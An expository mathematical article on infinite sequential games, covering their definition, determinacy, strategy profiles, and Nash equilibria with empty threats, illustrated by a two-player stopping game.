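# Infinite sequential games: Nash equilibrium and subgame-perfect equilibrium

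## Players, choices, infinite plays, outcomes and preferences

An infinite sequential game is a mathematical model in which decision makers, called players, take turns making choices without end, each knowing every choice made so far. Their choices form an infinite sequence that determines the outcome, and each player prefers some outcomes to others. Game theorists use the model for interactions with no agreed end, computer scientists use it for programs that should run indefinitely, and set theorists use it to prove theorems about sets of real numbers.

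Most of the theory concerns two kinds of stability. A Nash equilibrium is a collection of plans, one per player, in which no player can get an outcome they prefer by changing only their own plan. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a collection of plans that remains a Nash equilibrium after every possible beginning of the game, including beginnings that would never occur if the players followed the plans. Finite games with numerical payoffs always have both. The usual proof, backward induction, works back from the last move to the first, so it cannot be used for an endless game, which has no last move. Some infinite games have neither kind of equilibrium.

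Mycielski (1992), in *Games with Perfect Information*, a survey from a logician's perspective, concedes that infinite games are "not intended to be played in reality" but says they are worth studying for their beauty and their links with other mathematics. Le Roux (2015), in *Infinite subgame perfect equilibrium in the Hausdorff difference hierarchy*, gives more practical reasons. An infinite horizon is convenient in economics, and in computer science it helps in stating liveness, the requirement that a system keep doing something useful, such as a server answering every request.

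### The definition

The form of the definition used here comes from Le Roux (2013), in *Infinite Sequential Nash Equilibrium*. An infinite sequential game is a tuple ⟨A, C, d, O, v, (≺ᵢ)⟩, where

- A is a non-empty set of players;
- C is a non-empty set of choices. A finite sequence of choices is a history, and an infinite sequence of choices is a play;
- d is the turn function. It assigns to each history one player, the owner of that history, who chooses next;
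- O is a non-empty set of possible outcomes;
- v is the outcome function. It assigns one outcome to each play;
- ≺ᵢ is a binary relation on O, one for each player i. Read o ≺ᵢ o′ as "player i prefers o′ to o".

The game starts at the empty history, the sequence of length zero. The player who owns this history picks an element of C, which gives a history of length one. The owner of that history picks next, and so on forever. A player's strategy is a rule that fixes their choice at every history they own.

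The sets A, C and O may all be infinite. The turn function takes the whole history as input, so players need not alternate. In one game from *Non-existence of subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium in perfect information games with infinite horizon* (Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues, 2014), each choice is the name of the player who moves next. The definition excludes chance and hidden moves: one player moves at a time, and everybody sees the move. Mycielski rules out backgammon and bridge because they involve chance, and war because the generals move simultaneously.

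### The stopping game

The example throughout is a small game in which two players, a (she) and b (he), take turns, starting with a. At each turn the player may stop or continue. The outcome is y if a stops, z if b stops, and x if nobody ever stops.

In the tuple, A = {a, b}, C = {stop, continue} and O = {x, y, z}. The turn function assigns histories of even length, including the empty one, to a and histories of odd length to b. The outcome depends only on where the first "stop" occurs in the play, if there is one. The formal game has no end, so the players go on choosing after that, but their later choices don't affect the outcome. Infinitely many plays therefore share the outcome y, and infinitely many share z. Only the play in which every choice is "continue" has outcome x.

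Two versions of the game differ in a single preference. From worst to best:

- in both versions a ranks the outcomes z, y, x;
- in version 1, b ranks them x, z, y;
- in version 2, b ranks them z, x, y.

Player a most wants the game to continue for ever, and she would rather stop it herself than have b stop it. Player b most wants a to stop. His second choice is to stop the game himself in version 1, and for it to continue for ever in version 2.

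Le Roux states version 1 in this abstract form. Flesch and colleagues give it numerical payoffs, building on a game that Solan and Vieille published in 2003. Version 2 is the same game with b's payoff for stopping lowered from 1 to −1.

| Outcome | When it arises | Payoff to a | Payoff to b, version 1 | Payoff to b, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | a is the first to stop | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| z | b is the first to stop | −2 | 1 | −1 |
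| x | nobody ever stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change looks slight, but version 2 has a subgame-perfect equilibrium and version 1 has none.

### Finite games, legal moves, winners and payoffs

A game that ends can fit the definition in the same way as the stopping game. If every play that extends some history has the same outcome, the game is effectively over at that history. Le Roux calls the shortest such history a pseudo-leaf, after the leaves at which the tree of a finite game ends. In the stopping game, the history "continue, stop" is a pseudo-leaf with outcome z. A finite game is one in which every play reaches a pseudo-leaf within some fixed number of moves.

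In most real games the available moves change from turn to turn, but the definition uses a single set C. Le Roux takes C to be the union of all the sets of moves that ever occur. One must then specify what happens when a player picks a move that is not available. In Mycielski's encoding of chess, a choice is any configuration of pieces on the board, and the first player to break the rules loses, unless the game had already reached a win or a draw. With many players and many outcomes, "loses" may have no clear meaning, but one can instead treat each illegal choice as a second name for some legal one. A third way is to drop the single set C and define the game on a tree whose branches can differ from node to node. Le Roux's 2015 paper does this because its proofs cut trees into irregular pieces.

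Logicians mostly study win/lose games, which have two players and two outcomes, "a wins" and "b wins", with each player preferring his or her own win. Such a game is specified by the set C, the set D of histories that a owns, and the set W of plays that a wins. If the players strictly alternate, D consists of the histories of even length, and the game is called a Gale–Stewart game, after David Gale and Frank Stewart. Win/lose games are the smallest antagonistic games, which are two-player games where each player's preference is the reverse of the other's. Neither version of the stopping game is antagonistic, since both players prefer y to z.

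Economists usually give each player i a payoff function fᵢ, which assigns a real number to every play, and player i wants that number to be high. To turn such a game into a tuple, let an outcome be the full list of payoffs, one entry per player, and let player i prefer one list to another exactly when entry i is larger. Le Roux and Pauly (2018), in *Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games*, point out that it is also useful to fix a number ε > 0 and let player i prefer one list to another only when entry i is larger by more than ε. A Nash equilibrium for these preferences is an ε-equilibrium, a profile of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Approximate equilibria can therefore be studied in the same framework by changing ≺ᵢ.

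### Why preferences are relations and not numbers

The use of numbers for payoffs goes back at least to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. According to Le Roux's *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* (2007), they argued that more and more physical phenomena had become measurable, and that economic payoffs would some day be measurable too. Doubts soon arose, and Simon in 1955 and Blackwell in 1956 used lists of numbers for agents who care about several things with no common unit.

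Le Roux adds two small examples in which a player cannot rank all the options from worst to best. In the first, a benevolent player compares payoff lists for three people and prefers one list to another only if nobody gets less and somebody gets more. This player prefers (1, 3, 0) and (1, 2, 1) to (1, 2, 0), but has no preference between the first two. In the second, a player must choose between a left branch that pays either 0 or 5 and a right branch that pays 1, 2 or 3, with no probabilities given. The left branch has the better best case but the worse worst case, so the player has no reason to rule out either branch.

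Even a complete ranking of outcomes may not be representable by real numbers. Suppose each outcome is a pair of real numbers, and a player prefers the pair with the larger first number, using the second only to break ties. If a real-valued function u represented this ranking, then for every real r there would be a rational number between u(r, 0) and u(r, 1). These rationals would differ for different values of r, because every pair that starts with the smaller r ranks below every pair that starts with the larger. That would require uncountably many rationals, but there are only countably many. Le Roux and Pauly give such lexicographic combinations as one reason for working with orders.

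The better argument, to my mind's eye of the theory at least, is about bookkeeping.

The outcome function assigns each play an outcome that is the same for all players, and each player's relation compares those outcomes. Versions 1 and 2 of the stopping game share five of their six parts and differ only in b's relation. Because outcomes and preferences are separate, one can hold the preferences fixed, vary everything else, and ask which preferences guarantee an equilibrium in every game. Outcomes can also be lists of numerical payoffs, so the definition keeps what numbers provide and a ranking lacks, namely the size of a gain and the possibility of averaging over a lottery.

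### Acyclic relations, strict weak orders and linear orders

Few theorems hold for arbitrary preference relations. The weakest condition in common use is acyclicity, which forbids cycles o₁ ≺ o₂ ≺ … ≺ oₙ ≺ o₁. If a single player with the cyclic preference x ≺ y ≺ z ≺ x has to pick one of the three outcomes, the player will always prefer another, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. Le Roux proved, using the proof assistant Coq to check every step, that for given preferences, all finite games built from them have a Nash equilibrium if and only if the preferences are acyclic. An acyclic relation may contain x ≺ y and y ≺ z without relating x and z.

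A strict weak order is a ranking that allows ties. Three conditions define it:

- no outcome satisfies o ≺ o;
- if x ≺ y and y ≺ z, then x ≺ z;
- if neither x ≺ y nor y ≺ z holds, then x ≺ z does not hold either.

The last condition makes ties transitive, so outcomes fall into groups of equals and the groups are ranked from worst to best. A player who is indifferent between x and y and likes z better than both has a strict weak order. Preferring higher real-valued payoffs always produces one. The benevolent player does not have one in general. For this player, (1, 2, 1) is tied with both (1, 3, 0) and (1, 4, 0), but the player prefers (1, 4, 0) to (1, 3, 0). The ε-preference fails in the same way. With ε = 1, a payoff of 0.6 is no worse than 1.2 and 0 is no worse than 0.6, but 0 is worse than 1.2.

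A linear order is a strict weak order with no ties between different outcomes. All preferences in the stopping game are linear, so neither indifference nor missing comparisons cause what goes wrong in version 1.

### Open, closed and Borel sets of plays

The other half of the theory concerns how outcomes are assigned to plays, and describing this takes only a little topology. A set of plays is open if every play in it has a finite history such that all plays extending that history are also in the set. A set is closed if its complement is open, which means that every play outside the set has a finite history that no play in the set extends.

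In the stopping game, the set of plays with outcome y is open, because once player a has stopped first, no continuation can change that. The set with outcome z is open for the same reason. The set with outcome x contains only the play in which the players continue forever. It is closed, because any play in which someone stops is outside the set, however it continues after that. It is not open, because however long the players have continued, the next one may stop. Flesch and colleagues classify the three sets this way. In a finite game, by contrast, every outcome set is both open and closed.

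Many natural sets are neither open nor closed. One example is the set of plays with infinitely many L's in a game where a single player chooses L or R at every turn. Every finite history can be continued to a play in this set and also to a play outside it. For each n, however, the plays with at least one L after turn n form an open set, and the set of plays with infinitely many L's is the intersection of these open sets.

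The Borel sets form the smallest collection that contains the open sets and is closed under complements and countable unions, and hence under countable intersections. The Borel hierarchy sorts these sets into levels by the number of steps needed to build them from open sets. When C is uncountable, some theorems use a slightly larger collection, the quasi-Borel sets, which Le Roux defines by also allowing unions of any number of sets that lie inside disjoint open sets. The two collections are the same when C is countable.

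The corresponding notion for payoffs is continuity. A payoff function f is continuous if, for every play p and every ε > 0, p has a history such that every play extending that history has a payoff within ε of f(p). Suppose each choice is 0 or 1 and the payoff is the weighted sum of the choices, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. This payoff is continuous because the rest of the play can add at most 2/2ⁿ after n choices. The payoffs in the stopping game are discontinuous, but only at the play in which nobody stops. In that play a gets 0, but after any number of "continue" moves a single "stop" still brings her down to −1 or −2.

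### Determinacy

In a win/lose game, a winning strategy is one that wins whatever the opponent does. The players cannot both have one, because using the two strategies against each other would produce a single play, which only one player wins. The game is determined if one of the players has a winning strategy. *Determinacy of Infinitely Long Games* (Martin, 2020) defines the term the same way.

For games of a fixed finite length, determinacy follows almost directly from the rules for negating "there is" and "for every". *A Brief History of Determinacy* (Larson, 2010) credits this observation to Stanisław Ulam. The first player can force a win if there is a first move such that for every reply there is a next move, and so on, until the finished play lies in W. Negating this statement swaps each "there is" with "for every" and negates the final condition, which gives the statement that the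 second player can force a win. The argument fails for infinite games because they have no end at which to negate the final condition.

Using the axiom of choice, Gale and Stewart showed in 1953 that some infinite games are undetermined, meaning that neither player has a winning strategy, even with only two choices per turn. Mycielski gives a short proof. Once either player fixes a strategy, the plays still possible form a perfect set, which is a non-empty closed set with no isolated points. By a theorem of Bernstein, the space of all plays can be split into two parts, neither of which contains a perfect set. Suppose a wins on one part and b on the other. Then neither player has a winning strategy, because the plays that a strategy allows cannot all lie in the part where that player wins.

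Such a set W has no explicit description, however, and for sets that do have one the news is good. Two theorems matter most:

- Gale and Stewart (1953): if W is open or closed, the game is determined.
- Martin (1975): if W is a Borel set, the game is determined.

The second, known as Borel determinacy, answered a question from Gale and Stewart. Between the question and Martin's proof, Wolfe and then Davis settled the next levels of the Borel hierarchy one at a time. Le Roux and Pauly (2014), in *Weihrauch degrees of finding equilibria in sequential games*, recall Harvey Friedman's result that any proof of Martin's theorem must repeatedly use the axiom of replacement, which ordinary mathematics seldom needs. Simpler proofs have kept appearing. Buffard, Levrel and Mayo (2024), in *Borel Determinacy*, study games in which some plays end after finitely many moves, and each such ending is a loss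 for one designated player. They show that determinacy for these games is equivalent, level by level, to determinacy for games without endings.

Determinacy also applies to games with more than two outcomes if we group the outcomes into two classes. In version 1 of the stopping game, if y and z count as wins for b, the winning set is open and b has a winning strategy, which is to stop at the first opportunity. So b can guarantee an outcome at least as good as z.

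### Where the definition comes from

Infinite games and equilibria were first studied separately. Logicians' work on infinite games began with Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess, which treated an endless game as a draw. In the 1930s Mazur, Banach and Ulam posed problems about infinite games in the Scottish Book, a shared notebook of open questions, and Ulam asked which winning sets allow one player to force a win. Gale told Larson that he and Stewart did not know of this work when they took up the subject again. Logicians then studied increasingly complicated winning sets, nearly always in games with two players and two outcomes.

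Kuhn's paper on finite games and Gale and Stewart's paper both appeared in 1953, in the second volume of *Contributions to the Theory of Games*. Kuhn allowed many players and real-valued payoffs, and proved that every finite game of this kind has a Nash equilibrium. Later game theorists refined the notion of equilibrium and tended to assume continuous payoffs in infinite games, as Fudenberg and Levine did in 1983.

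Mertens and Neyman combined the two lines of work by using Borel determinacy to show that games with bounded, Borel-measurable payoffs have an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, a result Mertens published in 1987. Determinacy and equilibrium are linked because, as Le Roux notes, a pair of strategies in a win/lose game is a Nash equilibrium exactly when one of the two is a winning strategy. Determinacy is therefore the existence of a Nash equilibrium in the simplest interesting case. Le Roux's 2013 definition takes its infinite sequences and their topology from Gale and Stewart, and its many players and outcomes from the tradition of Kuhn. The main theorem of that paper assumes that all win/lose games built from a suitable class of sets are determined. It concludes that games with many players and many outcomes built from the same class have a Nash equilibrium, provided that no player's preference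 contains an endless chain of improvements. Le Roux then uses Martin's theorem to apply the result to Borel and quasi-Borel sets.

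## How strategies determine a play and its outcome

A strategy for player i is a function sᵢ : d⁻¹(i) → C, where d⁻¹(i) is the set of histories that i owns. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player. Because every history has exactly one owner, these strategies combine into a single function s from all histories to C, and Le Roux treats a profile as that function. The textbook definition in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon* (2025) differs only in that a strategy picks one of the moves available at each history the player owns, and picks nothing where the game is over.

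### Building the play

For a play p, write pₙ for the choice at position n, counting from 0, and p|n for the history formed by the first n choices. The play that a profile s induces from the start of the game satisfies

pₙ = s(p|n) for every n.

One applies s to the choices made so far, appends the result, and repeats. To find the play from some other history h of length k, one copies h and then applies the same rule:

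- pₙ = hₙ for n < k;
- pₙ = s(p|n) for n ≥ k.

The outcome function v then assigns the finished play its outcome.

In the stopping game, let σ be the profile in which both players stop at every history they own. The empty history belongs to a, so p₀ is "stop". The history "stop" belongs to b, so p₁ is also "stop", and so is every later action in the play. Player a stops first, so the outcome is y. Now let τ be the profile in which a always continues and b always stops. Then p₀ is "continue", p₁ is "stop", p₂ is "continue", and the play alternates forever. Player b stops first, so the outcome is z.

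Starting σ from the history "continue" gives a different result. Player b stops at once, and the outcome is z instead of y.

### Choices at histories that never occur

Under σ, player a stops at her first turn, so no history that begins with "continue" can arise, whatever b does. Her strategy still specifies what she would do after "continue, continue". Without that choice, nobody could work out what b gains or loses by continuing at the history "continue". Under σ, a would stop at her next turn, and b would get y, his favourite outcome. If her strategy were instead to continue for ever after that point, b could not get y by continuing. The choice also matters when a reconsiders her first move, since what follows depends on the rest of her strategy. The recursion from an arbitrary history also needs a choice at every history that might come next.

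Most entries of a profile have no effect on the play from the start. With two choices per turn, there are 2ⁿ histories of length n, and the play passes through only one of them. Two profiles induce the same play exactly when they agree at every history along it. For example, let σ′ be the profile that differs from σ only at the history "continue", where b now continues. Both profiles induce the infinite sequence of stops from the start, but from "continue", σ leads to z and σ′ leads to y.

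### Deviations and consistent plays

A unilateral deviation by player i replaces sᵢ with another strategy and keeps the other players' strategies fixed. The new profile can therefore differ from the old one only at histories where i moves. It may differ at one such history or at infinitely many.

The plays that a strategy leaves possible show what a deviation can achieve. A play p is consistent with sᵢ if pₙ = sᵢ(p|n) at every n for which i owns p|n, and P(sᵢ) is the set of all such plays. If a always continues, this set contains every play with "continue" at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, and the possible outcomes are x and z. If b always stops, the possible outcomes are y and z. Only the alternating play of τ is consistent with both strategies.

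In general, combining strategies means intersecting their sets of consistent plays, and once every player has a strategy, the intersection contains just the induced play. If one player's strategy is missing, the intersection of the others' sets contains exactly the plays that player can bring about, since he or she can make the choices that occur in any such play. So one can test a profile for profitable deviations by looking at plays, without listing strategies. For example, from the profile in which both players always continue, a can reach x or y but not z, and b can reach x or z but not y. In a win/lose game where a wins on the set W, her strategy sₐ is winning exactly when P(sₐ) lies inside W.

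### The game in strategic form

Players have preferences over outcomes but choose strategies. The usual bridge is to say that player i prefers profile s′ to profile s when i prefers the outcome that s′ induces from the start:

s ≺ᵢ s′ exactly when v(p(s)) ≺ᵢ v(p(s′)).

Le Roux and Pauly use this lifting to turn an infinite sequential game into a game in strategic form, which has only a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and each player's preference over strategy profiles. A Nash equilibrium of the sequential game is then a Nash equilibrium of the strategic-form game. Lifting preserves strict weak orders but usually not linear orders, because it ties different profiles that have the same outcome.

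Even in the stopping game each player has uncountably many strategies. Seen from the start, though, all that matters about a strategy is the turn at which its owner would first stop if nobody had stopped before. Suppose a would first stop at her m-th turn and b at his n-th, with ∞ for never. The outcome is x if both numbers are ∞, z if n is smaller than m, and y otherwise. A corner of the resulting infinite table looks like this:

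| | b stops at his 1st turn | b stops at his 2nd turn | b never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| a stops at her 1st turn | y | y | y |
| a stops at her 2nd turn | z | y | y |
| a never stops | z | z | x |

The same table would describe a game in which a and b each secretly write a number or ∞ on a slip of paper and a referee compares the slips. In that game, b observes nothing and has no chance to reconsider. The strategic form omits the order of moves and the histories, so it does not show what a player would want to do on reaching a given history. In the top row, b's plan to stop at his first turn does not affect the outcome, because a has already stopped. A Nash equilibrium may depend on such a plan even if b would regret carrying it out. Le Roux and Pauly also define a second lifting, which compares profiles from every history and yields subgame-perfect equilibrium.

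### Why there is exactly one play

The translation to strategic form requires every strategy profile s to induce exactly one play. The recursion constructs such a play. To prove uniqueness, suppose two different plays were both consistent with s, and let n be the first position where they differ. The history before n is the same in both plays, so s gives the same choice at n in both, which is a contradiction. Both arguments need an order of moves in which there is a first move and, after each move, a next one.

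Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2005), in *Trees and Extensive Forms*, ask when strategies fail to determine a play in games on much more general trees. They require that each play result from some strategy profile and that every profile induce exactly one play. These requirements are necessary and sufficient for a game to have a strategic form. If a profile "evaporates", as they put it, it induces no play, and the players have no outcome to evaluate. A game's rules can be complete, in that it is always clear who may do what, and still be inconsistent, because the permitted choices do not combine into a definite result.

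In continuous time, a strategy may fail to determine a play. Suppose a single player picks 0 or 1 at every moment t ≥ 0. The player's strategy is to pick 0 at time 0 and, at any later time, to pick 1 if every earlier pick was 0, and 0 otherwise. If the player picks 1 at some time t > 0, every earlier pick must have been 0, but then the strategy already required a 1 at time t/2. If the player never picks 1, the strategy required a 1 at every positive time. So no play is consistent with the strategy. The game has a beginning, but there is no next moment after time 0. In *Extensive Forms* (2016), Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger identify three conditions on the tree that hold exactly when every strategy profile induces one play. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) explains that one of them, weak up-discreteness, requires every decision to have immediate successors. In *Decision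 making in stochastic extensive form II*, Rapsch (2024) concludes that when these conditions fail, the words "strategy", "outcome" and "equilibrium" lose their rigorous meaning.

### Games with no first move

A game can also have discrete moves but no first stage. Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and Solan (2025), in *Games with infinite past*, study games played at stages …, −2, −1, 0, with finitely many players and finitely many options at each stage. The game ends after stage 0. By any stage the players have already made infinitely many choices, and a strategy may depend on all of them. Only finitely many stages remain, so every subgame is finite.

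Strategies keep their usual definition, but they no longer determine a play. For example, a single player who chooses 0 or 1 at each stage could have the strategy "choose 0 if every earlier choice was 1, and otherwise choose 1". A play of all 1s violates this strategy at every stage. If a play contains a 0, every choice before that 0 must be 1, but then the strategy also required a 0 at the previous stage. So no play is consistent with this strategy. The strategy "repeat the previous choice" has two consistent plays, all 0s and all 1s, and other strategies have uncountably many. A profile has at least one consistent play if its choices depend only on the last k stages, for a fixed k.

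Part of the uniqueness argument still holds, since two consistent plays that are identical up to some stage are also identical from then on. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues therefore sort plays into segments, putting two plays in the same segment if they differ at only finitely many stages. Within a segment, a profile has at most one consistent play. If a profile has several consistent plays, they are in different segments, which have no position in common. A profile can also have no consistent play because each player's strategy allows plays in some segment but no segment works for all the players.

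A profile may not determine a unique play, so an equilibrium here is a pair consisting of a profile and a play consistent with it. At every stage along the play, the profile must be a Nash equilibrium of the finite game that remains. This condition covers only deviations that begin at some stage. A strong equilibrium is a profile with exactly one consistent play, such that no player can change strategy, even at infinitely many stages, and do better in any play consistent with the new profile. Every strong equilibrium, paired with its play, is an equilibrium. Conversely, if at least two players move infinitely often along every play, each equilibrium play is also the play of some strong equilibrium.

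That converse offers limited reassurance. Suppose two players alternate, and player 1 wins if player 2 ever chooses 1. Player 2 could apparently win by always choosing 0. Yet the play in which both always choose 1 is an equilibrium play, because by any given stage player 2 has already lost. It is even a strong equilibrium play, because player 1 can use a strategy that has no consistent play outside this segment. If player 2 then switches to always choosing 0, no play results, so the switch does not count under the definition. The play in which both always choose 0 is also an equilibrium play, but player 2 wins it, whereas two equilibria of an ordinary win/lose game cannot have different winners.

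### When these games have an equilibrium

In a game with a last move and no first, backward induction produces a profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, but that profile may have no consistent play. Suppose a single player chooses 0 or 1 at each stage. The payoff is 0 if every choice is 1, and otherwise it is (1 − δ)(a₀ + δa₋₁ + δ²a₋₂ + …), where aₙ is the choice at stage n and δ lies between 0 and 1. The player wants to choose 0 exactly once, as early as possible, but there is no earliest stage. Backward induction yields the strategy "choose 0 if every earlier choice was 1, and otherwise choose 1", which has no consistent play, and the game has no equilibrium.

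The existence proofs work with sets of plays instead. For each stage n, let Rₙ be the set of plays whose part from n onward is an equilibrium play of the finite game left at that point. Each Rₙ is non-empty, since finite games have equilibria, and the sets shrink as n decreases. If the sets are also closed, Cantor's theorem on nested compact sets implies that some play belongs to all of them. The players can follow that play and answer any deviation with the equilibrium of the remaining finite game.

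Closedness holds under two conditions. Payoffs must be continuous, meaning here that a long enough final stretch of the play determines them to within any desired error. The turn function must also be continuous, meaning that who moves at a given stage may depend on only finitely many of the preceding choices. Under both conditions, an equilibrium exists. The following example shows why the second condition is needed. Let player 1 move at every stage before 0, and let player 2 move at stage 0 only if player 1 has always chosen 1; otherwise player 1 moves then too. Player 1 wants 1s, discounted as above, and player 2 wants a 0. Player 1 should give up one early 1 to keep player 2 from moving, but again there is no earliest stage at which to do so.

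Whether a win/lose game with alternating moves has an equilibrium depends on the Borel rank of its winning set. Open and closed sets have rank 1, where membership in an open set now depends on a final stretch of the play. Countable unions of closed sets and countable intersections of open sets have rank at most 2, and a further round of countable unions and complements gives rank 3. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists whenever the winning set has rank at most 2, and give a game of rank 3 that has none. In ordinary infinite games, Martin's theorem guarantees an equilibrium for every Borel winning set.

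An equilibrium in such a game requires a play along which the same player could force a win from every position. The counterexample gives each player two choices and has no such play. Suppose each player makes one of the two choices only finitely often, and call it that player's rare choice. The winner is the player whose final unbroken run of rare choices began earlier. In any play of this kind, player 1 could win by making only her rare choice from the turn just before player 2's final run began, and player 2 could do the same to her. Similar rules cover plays in which a player makes both choices infinitely often. Each player can therefore force a win from some position along every play, so no equilibrium exists. Adding an infinite future does not guarantee an equilibrium, because the choices after stage 0 may have no effect on who wins.

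## Nash equilibrium and the threats it allows

In a game with a first move, every strategy profile induces exactly one play, so a player can judge a change of strategy by comparing two outcomes. Write s₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i, and p(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for the play that results when i switches to tᵢ and the others keep to s. The profile s is a Nash equilibrium if there is no player i and no strategy tᵢ such that

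v(p(s)) ≺ᵢ v(p(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)).

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can get an outcome they prefer by changing only their own strategy. A change that achieves this is called a profitable deviation.

Le Roux splits this definition into two parts, the profiles a player can turn the current one into and the outcomes that player prefers. Neither part requires numbers or even an ordering. Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues (2026), in *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations*, use the definition with no condition on the preferences. As we saw, cyclic preferences can leave even a one-player game without an equilibrium. If a relation contains o ≺ᵢ o, no profile with outcome o can be an equilibrium, because even keeping the same strategy counts as an improvement. A player with an empty relation never has a reason to deviate.

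The definition rules out better alternatives, but it does not require the equilibrium outcome to be at least as good as every alternative. Le Roux (2018), in *From winning strategy to Nash equilibrium*, notes that his ≺ is the complement of the inverse of the relation that game theorists traditionally call preference. The two requirements agree for a player who can rank everything, but they differ for the benevolent player from the first section, who has no preference between the payoff lists (1, 3, 0) and (1, 2, 1). If that player has to pick one of the two, either pick is a Nash equilibrium, although the player considers neither list at least as good as the other.

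### Win/lose games

Recall that a win/lose game has a Nash equilibrium if and only if it is determined. The proof is short.

If a has a winning strategy, pairing it with any strategy of b gives an equilibrium. Player a already has the outcome she wants, and b cannot change it because a wins every play consistent with her strategy. The same argument works with the roles exchanged. Conversely, suppose a pair of strategies is an equilibrium and a wins the play it induces. Then b has no strategy that beats hers, since he would otherwise switch to it, so her strategy is winning.

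This argument does not depend on turns or histories, and Le Roux states it for any two-player win/lose game in strategic form. So the undetermined games of Gale and Stewart have no Nash equilibrium, because the loser always has another strategy that would have beaten the winner's.

If player a has a winning strategy, it forms a Nash equilibrium with any strategy of player b, however foolish. For example, b may plan to lose the game from a history where a has blundered and he could force a win. Player a's choices need to be sensible only at histories that can arise while she follows her strategy.

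### The equilibria of the stopping game

As before, let m and n be the turns at which a and b would first stop, with ∞ for never. A player who deviates can change his or her own number to anything, but not the other player's. That leaves four cases:

| Plans | Outcome | Outcomes a can reach alone | Outcomes b can reach alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither would ever stop (m = n = ∞) | x | x, y | x, z |
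| b stops first (n < m) | z | y, z | z, and also y if m is finite or x if m = ∞ |
| a stops first, b would stop later (m ≤ n < ∞) | y | y, z | y, and also z if m > 1 |
| a stops first, b would never stop (m < n = ∞) | y | x, y | y, and also z if m > 1 |

No equilibrium has outcome z in either version, because z is a's worst outcome and she can always get y instead by stopping at her first turn. The profile τ, in which a always continues and b always stops, is therefore not an equilibrium.

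Outcome x occurs only if neither player ever stops. Player a then has no reason to deviate, because x is her favourite outcome. Player b's only alternative is to stop, which yields z. In version 1 he prefers z, so he would stop, and x is not an equilibrium outcome. In version 2 he prefers x, so he never stops, and the profile is an equilibrium.

The remaining outcome, y, is b's favourite in both versions, so he has no profitable deviation. Only x would be better for a, and she can reach it only if b would never stop. In that case, she raises her payoff from −1 to 0 by continuing forever. If b plans to stop at some turn, a gets z and a payoff of −2 by continuing past that turn, and she still gets y if she changes when she stops but stops before b. So y is an equilibrium outcome exactly when m ≤ n < ∞.

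Therefore, y is the only equilibrium outcome in version 1, and x and y are the only ones in version 2. In both versions, y depends on b's plan to stop at a history that play never reaches because a stops first.

The plan need not be immediate. Suppose a plans to stop at her third turn and b at his thousandth. If a never stopped, b would still stop eventually, and a late z is as bad for her as an early one because payoffs in this game do not depend on time. She could delay her own stop until her thousandth turn, but she would gain nothing. The profile σ, in which both players stop at every opportunity, is the case m = n = 1. Changing b's choice at "continue" gives the profile σ′, where n = 2, which is also an equilibrium.

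In version 2, player a does better in the equilibrium at x and player b in the one at y. The equilibrium at y is possible because b plans to stop.

### What the definition tests

To test whether player i is satisfied, we compare the outcome of the play with the outcomes that i could reach against s₋ᵢ. Player i's choices at histories off that play do not affect i's test, because i can change them when deviating.

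Such choices can still matter a great deal for the other players. In σ in version 2, b plans to stop at the history "continue". If he planned never to stop, the outcome would still be y, but a would then be able to reach x. His plan to stop therefore deters her completely, even though it makes no difference to his own outcome in the test.

Some choices do not affect whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium. The game can reach "continue, continue" only if both players deviate from σ, and the definition considers deviations by one player at a time, so player a's choice there can be anything. In general, a choice off the play can matter only if some player other than the one making it could bring the game to that history by deviating alone.

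This is reasonable if players fix their plans in advance. *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, a textbook chapter, explains that the strategic form assumes each player chooses a plan "once and for all" and cannot modify it as events unfold. In a sequential game, however, b would see that a had continued before his own turn came, and in version 2 stopping at that point would give him his worst outcome. Le Roux and Pauly call such a plan an empty threat, a declaration that a player will act against his or her own interests if the game reaches a certain position. An empty threat can sustain an equilibrium as long as it keeps the other players away from that position. Subgame-perfect equilibrium is the usual way to rule out such threats.

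Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, gives the example of a car park whose only entrance is too narrow for two cars to pass. The drivers need a rule about who goes first, for example that leaving cars have priority and that cars alternate when there are queues on both sides. Suppose they add a penalty that if anyone drives through out of turn, all the other cars stop for good. No driver then gains by jumping the queue, so the rule and the penalty together form a Nash equilibrium. But the other drivers would have to carry out the penalty, and since they want to get home too, it is hard to see why they would stop forever because one stranger was impatient.

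A plan for positions that play never reaches can also keep everyone at a bad outcome, including the player who makes it. *The Weak Negotiation Function* (Brice, 2026) describes a game with three positions in a row. One player controls the first position and may stay there or move to the second. The other player controls the second and may stay there or move to the third. Both get 1 if they reach the third position and 0 otherwise. It is an equilibrium for both players to move on, but it is also an equilibrium for the first to stay forever because the second plans to do the same. Each then gets 0, and neither can do better alone, because the first player could only move the game to the second position and the second player never gets a turn. It seems odd to call the second player's plan a threat, since that player gains nothing from it, but the definition of Nash equilibrium does not distinguish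 it from other threats.

Promises work in the same way. *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* (Bruyère and Raskin, 2025) describes a game in which player 1 wants to reach a target in as few steps as possible, and player 2 wants the play to visit another position infinitely often. Player 2 controls the crossing on the way to the target, and player 1 decides whether the play ever visits player 2's position. In one equilibrium, player 1 keeps returning to the crossing, player 2 keeps sending him back, and neither achieves their goal. In another, player 1 keeps heading for the crossing until he reaches the target, then visits player 2's position again and again. Player 2 lets him through, and both prefer this result. Player 1 carries out his promise, but the equilibrium also depends on what he plans to do if player 2 refuses, although player 2 never does.

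How effective a threat is depends on who can move after whom. If two players with the preferences of version 1 play a short finite game from Le Roux and Pauly, the only equilibrium outcome is z, although both players prefer y to z. Player b either ends the game with outcome z or passes the move to a, who then chooses between x and y. Player a would choose x, which b ranks below z, so b ends the game at once. Nobody moves after a, so no threat can deter her from choosing x. In the stopping game, b always has another turn after hers, and the same preferences lead to y.

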